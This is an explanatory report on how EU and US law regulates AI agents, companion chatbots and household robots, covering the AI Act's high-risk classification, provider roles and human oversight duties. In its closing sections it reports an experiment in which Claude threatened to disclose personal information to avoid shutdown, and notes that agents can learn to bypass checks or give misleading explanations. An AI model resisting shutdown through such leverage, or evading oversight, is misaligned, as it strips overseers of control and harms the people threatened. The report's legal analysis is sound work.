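# Regulatory gaps for AI agents, companion chatbots and robots

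## AI agents, companion chatbots and robots, and the human operator the law assumes

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly treat an AI system as a tool that a company builds and a person operates. That person reads the output and decides what happens next. A loan officer, for example, can ignore a credit score. AI agents, companion chatbots, and robots that run on learned models do not fit this description well. Lawmakers, especially in the European Union and the United States, are still working out how far their existing rules cover these systems and where they need new ones.

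An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with limited human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. It found suppliers for the speciality drinks that staff wanted, but it also kept selling metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the month ended in a loss. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums are trivial and newer models may well run a shop better, but the example matters for regulation because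 the agent made its sales and discounts without a person approving each one first.

A companion chatbot is designed for, or capable of, a continuing human-like social or emotional relationship with a user, though the exact definition varies by statute. Therapy chatbots are one example. Their users exchange messages with a program that may use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Nearly three in four US teenagers have used an AI companion and half use one regularly, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, a digest of legal scholarship. The person who reads everything such a chatbot writes is also the person it affects, and may be a fourteen-year-old who is alone.

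Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. 1X advertises *NEO*, its humanoid robot for the home, as arriving with "basic autonomy" and growing more capable over time. The company planned to deliver the first units to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. A 1X employee can remotely supervise the robot at scheduled times for chores it does not know, such as laundry. Outside those sessions, people can judge what the robot's arm does only after it has happened.

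So the effects of all three reach people before any independent human has reviewed them.

### Rules before sale and liability after harm

The law can control a technology by setting conditions that a product must meet before anyone sells it, or by deciding who pays after an injury. Most legal systems do both, since the prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, belongs mainly to the first type and takes its procedures from European product safety law. It assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the roles. The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity".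 The provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers usually do this themselves, and the Act requires an outside body only in limited circumstances.

Many of those requirements are vague. For instance, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy. European standards bodies fill in the detail by writing technical documents called harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to have met the requirement it covers. These standards are late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

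Liability after harm depends on older, more general doctrines. Under product liability, a maker is responsible for a defective product; under negligence, a person is responsible for failing to take reasonable care; and under contract, the parties are responsible for what they promised. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, no major jurisdiction had enacted legislation directly on liability for autonomous agents' actions as of mid-2026, and attempts to apply the old doctrines by analogy had given inconsistent results. The handbook advises practitioners to assume that the deployer will pay unless a contract allocates the cost otherwise, which is prudent engineering advice but not settled law.

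Both approaches are easier to apply when there is a human operator. Where technology has removed the operator, legislators have sometimes given the operator's legal responsibility to someone else, as *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) shows for self-driving cars. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, which is legally liable while the car drives itself. Germany makes the vehicle's "keeper", who is much like its owner, strictly liable when the car needs minimal human input. Perlo and colleagues regard the British roles as useful precedents for other robots, but they caution that such roles were easier to create for cars because motoring law already existed; care robots have no comparable body of law.

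### Three assumptions in the EU AI Act

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a meaningful boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable over time, and that one can divide responsibility among clearly separate human roles. They accept that these assumptions may work for conventional AI but consider them brittle for agents. Their article covers only agents, but companions and home robots strain the same assumptions, partly in other ways.

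The boundary depends largely on a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, treats this reliance on a static purpose as a basic flaw, because an agent finds unprogrammed routes to its goal while it runs. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but misuse is hard to foresee when an agent's reach depends on tools and permissions that a customer adds later. Users of companion chatbots redraw the boundary when they treat a chatbot offered for general conversation as a therapist or partner. The maker of the home robot NEO says the range of chores it can do will widen after the sale.

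A check before sale is reliable only while the system's risk stays about the same. The Act allows for change through the idea of a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But an agent can become riskier without being modified, as Anthropic's shopkeeper did when it moved to a newsroom with new customers. The same may be true of companion chatbots. Clare Huntington, a family law scholar whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that users become vulnerable through the attachments they form, which would mean that the risk can grow over months while the software stays the same. Robots' behaviour keeps changing after sale because of updates and operating data. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported growing support at a Singapore summit for continuous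 testing and monitoring instead of relying on one-time certification alone.

The division of roles may be the weakest of the three. An agent typically involves one company that supplies a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many distinct tasks and be built into many different systems), another that builds the agent on it, and a deployer. The model's supplier cannot foresee every combination of tools its model will be used with, while the agent's builder knows the tools but not the model's inner workings. The firms that make the tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act barely applies to them.

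Someone who confides in a companion chatbot or owns a household robot uses it for personal purposes and so is not a deployer under the Act. Deployers must assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, so nobody in a private household has that duty unless the company itself counts as the deployer. 1X makes the NEO robot, trains its model and supplies the remote supervisor, which should make it easier to know whom to blame. It is much less clear whether 1X uses the robot "under its authority", as a deployer does, during a supervised session in a customer's home.

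### Three kinds of regulatory gap

People call several different failures a regulatory gap, and it helps to keep them apart because they need different repairs.

A **missing rule** is the simplest kind of gap, where no legal duty covers the conduct or the harm. Only a legislature, or a court willing to extend an existing doctrine, can create that duty.

An **unworkable duty** is a legal duty that nobody can sensibly perform. The AI Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state", for example with a stop button. If an agent has already sent the money or deleted the files, there may be no safe state left to return to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. Read strictly,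 this would keep such agents off the European market once the high-risk duties apply, which the drafters of the oversight clause probably did not intend. Stricter enforcement would expose the problem without solving it, so either the duty or the technology has to change.

An **unenforceable rule** is clear and feasible, but breaches go undetected or unpunished. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents where they can establish a causal link to the system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that harm from an agent may arise from the interaction of the model, external tools and deployment settings, and that several companies may hold the evidence. Individuals also cannot sue under the Act, although other EU law may let them. Detection and punishment therefore fall almost entirely on public authorities, which need staff, expertise and access to data more than they need new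 prohibitions.

Because of the postponement, the high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone, so some of what looks like a gap in 2026 is a rule that has not taken effect.

### Which risks existing policy covers

Perlo and colleagues made the broadest attempt to map missing rules for robots, reviewing policy in the US, the UK and the EU. They list twelve risks from embodied AI and rate how well existing frameworks address each one for three related technologies: classic robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual agents. The possible ratings are high coverage, partial coverage that probably needs significant adjustment, and a significant lack of frameworks.

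| Risk | Classic robots | Autonomous vehicles | Virtual agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm, accidental harm | High or partial | High or partial | High or partial |
| Privacy violations | High or partial | High or partial | High or partial |
| Misinformation | High or partial | Significant lack | High or partial |
| Bias, accountability and liability, trust and transparency | High or partial | High or partial | High or partial |
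| Labour displacement, inequality, power concentration | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |
| Human attachment to embodied AI | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |
| Transformative effects on society | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |

Sixteen of the 36 ratings show a significant lack. The economic ones are unsurprising, since preventing inequality has never been a safety regulator's job. The gap on human attachment is harder to explain, because it concerns harm to an identifiable user from an identifiable product, which consumer protection normally covers. Perlo and colleagues expect a robot's physical presence to amplify the dependence people already develop on conversational AI, and they foresee owners falling in love with a robot and suffering when someone alters it or resets its memory. They think the AI Act's protection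 of fundamental rights could cover such cases, but only with further specification.

These ratings are judgements based on a review that the paper describes as not exhaustive. They date from 2025, so they don't account for companion-chatbot statutes passed since then. Rating the rules for technologies related to embodied AI was reasonable, because most rules on embodied AI so far concern vehicles, but a framework that suits a welding arm may do little for a robot in a nursery. The review also leaves out China, where, according to MLex, the start-up Galbot already has humanoid robots working in shops, warehouses and pharmaceutical operations.

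### The case that existing law is enough

Some lawyers think the main task is to apply existing law. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent satisfies every element of the AI Act's definition of an AI system, including "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The definition does not use the word "agent", and they regard this as deliberate, since a law that regulates systems rather than architectures need not be amended for each new design. They also consider eight other EU instruments alongside the Act, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the revised Product Liability Directive.

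On their account, what an agent does determines which rules apply. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk and also falls under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. One that answers customers and processes refunds faces mainly transparency and data protection duties. They therefore advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

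Similar arguments exist for companion chatbots. In scholarship surveyed by The Regulatory Review, Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero proposes that judges apply product liability to chatbots, so that harmed users could claim a defective design or a failure to warn. Carolyn Wheeler, in the same survey, proposes that the US Food and Drug Administration regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices. For robots, the EU already has a machinery regulation. The Digital Omnibus moved AI-enabled machinery out of most of the AI Act and into that regulation to avoid overlaps, with matching AI requirements due by August 2028. Perlo and colleagues want new certification schemes, but they too warn that adding rules without regard to existing ones could impede safety.

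The two camps disagree less about agents than their conclusions suggest. Gardhouse and colleagues also hold that the AI Act applies to agents, and they see the problem as "regulatory fit" rather than scope. Nannini and colleagues concede that some high-risk agents cannot comply, and note that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Critics therefore seem mostly wrong that EU law lacks rules for agents, but they have a fairly strong case that its duties are unworkable.

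The argument that existing law can cover these systems is harder to sustain for companion chatbots. The proposals based on product liability and medical-device law describe what courts and agencies could do, but it is uncertain how many will do it. A product liability claim also requires a defect and an injury that a court will recognise, and a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot that works as its maker intended may be unable to show either.

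## How laws decide which AI agents face strict rules

Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties only on high-risk AI systems. An agent outside that category is still subject to the bans and some transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI, but its provider need not carry out a conformity assessment or design it for human oversight. The classification depends on whether the agent is an AI system, whether it falls into one of two high-risk groups, and what its provider intended it to do.

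### Agents as AI systems

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence its environment. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet this definition. For example, an agent that accumulates a memory of earlier tasks shows adaptiveness, and one that sends emails or edits a database influences a virtual environment.

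The European Commission takes the same view. Its help desk answer for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, describes the existing definitions as "sufficient to cover AI agents", although the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Commission also notes that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model. The Act regulates that model separately from the system built around it, and only the system can be high-risk.

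### Regulated products and listed uses

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain at length the two routes to high-risk status in Article 6.

An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU product safety laws in Annex I of the Act and requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. Lifts and medical devices are examples of products these laws cover. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this rule. According to the European Union's text, a system that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that answers passengers' questions in a lift would therefore not be high-risk under this rule, but one that controls the doors probably would be. Machinery, which includes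 many robots, now follows its own regulation.

The other route, which matters more for software agents, is a list of uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk, although the Commission can amend the list through secondary legislation.

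How much damage an agent could do is a poor guide to its legal class. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of agent types, a coding agent that writes and deploys software falls mainly under the EU AI Act's transparency rules and the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. An accounting agent that triggers payments raises mostly data protection questions, but it becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. Either agent could ruin a small company without being used for anything the Act lists as high-risk.

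An AI system's autonomy does not affect whether the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk. The European Commission writes in its draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. An agent that rejects loan applicants on its own is in the same category as a program that scores them for a bank clerk. The Act addresses the absence of a human operator through the oversight duties that apply once a system is classed as high-risk.

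There is one exemption, in Article 6(3), for systems that fall under a listed use but do not materially influence the decision. A provider can claim it in four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
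- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files.

Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. A system can never qualify if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or reliability.

Companies that build agents from many small parts may be tempted to claim the exemption for each part, since each looks harmless on its own. The draft closes this loophole by requiring linked components to be assessed as a single system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and it names agentic systems as an example. Its wording is slightly inconsistent, because one paragraph limits this rule to components that serve a high-risk purpose together, while a later one could be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system. A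 tool that only converts CVs between file formats might therefore qualify for the exemption under the first paragraph but not under the later one.

### Agents sold for any task

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider has to determine before the product goes on sale. That is reasonable for a program that scores exam papers, but a general agent has no comparable purpose because customers decide what to use it for after the sale. The same agent may book a flight in the morning and compare job applicants in the afternoon, with no change to its software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also finds that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern.

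Without further rules, a provider could advertise an agent for any use and then disclaim the regulated uses in its small print. The European Commission addresses this in paragraph 12 of the draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and treat the system as high-risk. This applies especially where the system is capable of such uses and they are reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

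The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that it may set a high bar. Many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. On the Commission's reading, they would have to either drop those references and rule out the uses everywhere, or meet the high-risk requirements.

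The presumption makes the rules harder to evade, but it could be challenged in court. The Act distinguishes the intended purpose, which the provider specifies, from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Paragraph 12 treats foreseeability as evidence of intention, which makes the two much harder to separate. A court might accept this if the advertising shows a recruiter at work, but it would be harder to justify if the provider has said nothing about recruitment.

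The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading.

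### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a manufacturing firm an office agent that reads email, edits documents and manages calendars. Months later, the firm has 300 applications for one job, so a manager connects the agent to the recruitment inbox and tells it to rank the candidates.

This use is clearly high-risk because Annex III covers systems meant for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. In its draft, the European Commission classes a very similar tool, which produces a list such as "top 5 candidates", as high-risk even though recruiters can override its ranking. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply, because ranking applicants means evaluating them from their personal data.

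It is harder to say who must comply. When the agent went on sale, the software company was its provider and the manufacturer was only a deployer. The answer now depends on how the software company had described its product.

If the software company had sold the agent for any office task, the agent was high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft interpretation. In that case, the company remains the provider and should have completed a conformity assessment before the sale. The manufacturer is the deployer and has lighter duties.

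If the company had consistently limited the agent to other work, the agent was not high-risk when it was sold. By using it to rank candidates, the manufacturer has changed its intended purpose and made it high-risk. Article 25(1) of the Act then makes the manufacturer the provider. It must now meet all of a provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management, for software it did not write and may not be able to inspect. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, also becomes its provider.

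The Digital Omnibus changed what a software company owes when someone else turns its system into a high-risk one. Under the amended Article 25(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the company had "clearly specified" that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

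| How the maker presented the agent | Status when sold | Provider once the firm ranks applicants | What the maker owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any office task, or with recruitment among its examples | High-risk, on the Commission's draft reading | The maker | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| For limited other tasks, with no statement about high-risk changes | Not high-risk | The firm | Documentation, known failure modes and technical access |
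| For limited other tasks, with high-risk changes clearly ruled out | Not high-risk | The firm | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |

A well-advised maker will explicitly exclude high-risk uses, which keeps its agent out of the high-risk category and also releases it from having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. This is partly fair, since the customer broke the terms. But it leaves responsibility with a customer that may not know it has become a provider and has no right to help from the company that understands the agent. It is also unclear whether a single instruction from one manager is enough to modify a system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this question.

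The amended Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that officials wanted to include suppliers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable, and the final text does both. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not. Companies that make the tools that agents use have few other obligations under the Act, but they take on this one when somebody builds their product into a high-risk system.

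### Duties on the model inside the agent

Developers of general-purpose models have duties that do not depend on how anyone uses the model. They must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation, so a model's suitability for agents can bring it under the stricter rules, unlike under Article 6.

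Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. Its signatories undertake to assess four risks in every case:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, where the model helps someone to cause an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control**, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
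- **Cyber offence**, where the model enables large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose. Loss of control and cyber offence are the risks most directly relevant to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself addresses relatively little.

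But the Code covers harm on a very large scale. It would do little for the 300 job applicants, and a chatbot that manipulates one lonely user fits poorly into a category about large populations and important decision-makers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, points out that following the Code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

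### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The rules apply in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency for agents that interact with people |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
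| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. They were delayed because the standards bodies were late. According to the European Parliament, these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

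The dates matter because the high-risk duties do not automatically apply to older products. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system on the market before the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the European Union's text, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline can also keep selling identical units afterwards. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

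How long a recruitment agent launched in November 2027 stayed exempt would therefore depend largely on what counts as a significant design change. Companies often replace the models inside their agents, so most exemptions would end quickly if each replacement counted. If only a redesign of the whole product counted, an agent could remain exempt for years while its abilities changed greatly.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that Brussels has mainly given itself more time. Raposo objects that the high-risk duties are excessive, which is almost the opposite of the worry that they miss dangerous agents. For agents, the criticism that the changes are cosmetic is largely fair. The Omnibus improved cooperation between companies but left the intended-purpose test in place.

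### Whether the test suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act fits agents poorly partly because the EU adopted it before agents were in wide use. They also point out that agents are not necessarily high-risk, so most of the Act's substantive duties may not apply to them. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026), Nannini and colleagues argue that this kind of criticism overlooks technical standards and the other EU laws that an agent triggers, which is where they say compliance actually happens.

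Nannini and colleagues have the stronger argument when an agent has a known job. A company that sells a recruitment agent can identify which listed use, data protection rules and draft standards apply without a new category for agents, but it has difficulty meeting the requirements.

The paper's method works less well for a general office agent. The maker cannot complete the recommended inventory of actions and affected people, because customers choose the tasks and add tools later. The maker could limit the tools and tasks until an inventory became possible, and perhaps the law should encourage this, but these limits would remove much of what makes the product worth buying.

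The critical papers on the coming standards provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Nannini and colleagues expect the drafts to address agents within their scopes. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit, predicts that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work there, so that report and *Regulating AI Agents* should not count as two independent confirmations. Most of the standards are unfinished, so nobody can test either prediction yet.

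### American tests based on the decision

Some US states avoid the problem of intended purpose by regulating organisations' use of automated technology to make important decisions about people. The maker's intent matters much less under these rules, so a general agent is covered when an employer uses it to choose whom to hire.

Colorado passed the best-known law of this kind in 2024. Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, education, lending, housing, insurance or health care. It never took effect in that form. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the idea of a consequential decision and covers technology that materially influences one. It relies more than the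 2024 law on notices, explanations and human review, and less on a general duty to prevent discrimination.

California's privacy regulator has a similar but shorter list of "significant decisions", which includes hiring, pay, lending, housing, education and health care. Its rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

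However, the Californian rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover an employer if a person who understands the agent's ranking reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. In the EU, the agent would still be high-risk even with such a reviewer. California's approach gives employers a reason to keep a competent human involved, but also to describe a hurried glance at a list as a review. Colorado's test is harder to avoid in this way because a ranking can materially influence a decision that a human formally makes.

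For the manufacturer with 300 applicants, responsibility is quicker to establish under the American tests than under Article 25, because the firm that makes the hiring decision is responsible from the outset. The American tests are of little use when an agent deletes a customer's files or pays the wrong supplier, since neither action decides anyone's job, loan or home.

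## Human oversight duties when agents act on their own

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies regardless of a system's risk class, protects people from some decisions that software makes alone. Both rules rely on a person having enough time and information to change the outcome, which an overseer may lack when an agent takes a new step every few seconds.

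### What an overseer must be able to do

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
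- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties do not require a person to approve each step in advance. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Some exceptions apply to police and border authorities. For other systems, oversight must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. A provider could therefore argue that a good alarm is enough oversight for some agents.

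The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Deployers must assign competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it when serious risks arise, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to set up the more complex measures a provider specifies. This reading is open to dispute, because deployers must also follow the instructions for use, and a regulator could treat the oversight measures as part of those instructions.

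Agents make several items on the list harder to meet. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic kill switch works only if somebody has anticipated the event that should trigger it. An agent's explanation of its reasoning may also mislead an overseer, since research has found that such explanations do not always reflect what shaped the model's behaviour. The law firm Bristows adds that training by reward can teach an agent to bypass a check if that helps it reach its goal. When several agents hand tasks to one another, there may be no human who sees the intermediate steps.

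### Nominal approval and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or rejecting a job application would usually qualify. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

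The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. If a manager clicks "approve" under an agent's list of rejected applicants, the employer can claim that a human made the decision and that the article does not apply. European data protection authorities wrote in guidelines finalised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and the review is more than a token gesture.

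Courts have been similarly sceptical. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated credit scores and left the lending decisions to banks. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank cannot explain the score and the agency, having formally made no decision, would not have to.

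By this reasoning, an agent's ranking of 300 job applicants could count as the decision even if a manager signs every rejection letter. It is unclear how closely the manager would have to follow the ranking. The decisive step is also harder to identify when an agent takes several steps in a row. An agent might discard 100 applications as incomplete before it ranks the rest, and even a manager who studied the ranking carefully would not learn about them.

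Article 22 is no help when an agent deletes a database or overpays a supplier, because neither action is a decision about a person.

### How long review takes

Suppose an agent makes 1,200 tool calls in an eight-hour shift, or one every 24 seconds. A tool call is a single use of another program, for example to send an email or change a record. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each call, reviewing them all takes ten hours. Either the agent waits for approval and loses much of its speed, or the reviewer falls steadily behind and approves actions the agent has already taken.

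If software flags only 5% of the calls, the reviewer can check those 60 in half an hour. One person could then, in theory, supervise 16 such agents in a shift, which is why companies find this arrangement attractive. But safety then depends on the flagging software. If ten of the 1,200 calls are harmful, the software flags nine of them, and the reviewer recognises two-thirds of those nine, then six harmful calls are stopped and four go through. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the tenth, because reviewers see only flagged calls.

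These figures are illustrative. Thirty seconds is probably too little time to review a call that can only be understood from the fifty calls before it.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

Assuming that a reviewer misses a third of the errors is not especially pessimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

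Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better. This complicates human oversight, because companies will most want agents for tasks that the agents do better than their staff. But a reviewer who slightly lowers average performance can still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

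Neither study involved people supervising an agent through a long task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data on this from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without individual approval of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have replaced approving each action with watching the agent and stepping in. The data do not include how many errors either group missed.

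The AI Act addresses automation bias mainly by making overseers aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This seems right, since a warning in the manual is unlikely to help a reviewer whose employer expects 60 approvals in half an hour.

### Measuring accuracy without a right answer

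Overseers also need to know how reliable a system is. *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

Measuring accuracy and consistency works for a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. If a classifier labels 1,000 test images and agrees with experts on 950, its accuracy is 95%, and the provider can repeat the test a year later to check for consistency. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance while balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Two competent officials might allocate the same flats differently without either being wrong. Testers can't calculate accuracy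 without a correct allocation to compare against. Checking consistency doesn't solve the problem, because testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

Accuracy is hard to report usefully for long tasks, even when every step has a right answer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them. A provider could truthfully declare 99% accuracy and still tell the customer little about whether the agent will do the whole job properly.

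An agent can also achieve its goal by unacceptable means. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, working in a simulated company, learned from emails that management planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A metric that counted only completed goals would not penalise this threat.

Robustness, meaning stable behaviour under changing conditions, fits agents better, but the examples in Article 15 are backup systems and fail-safe plans, which deal with technical faults. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that raised margins at drivers' expense by colluding. No component had failed, so a backup system would not have helped.

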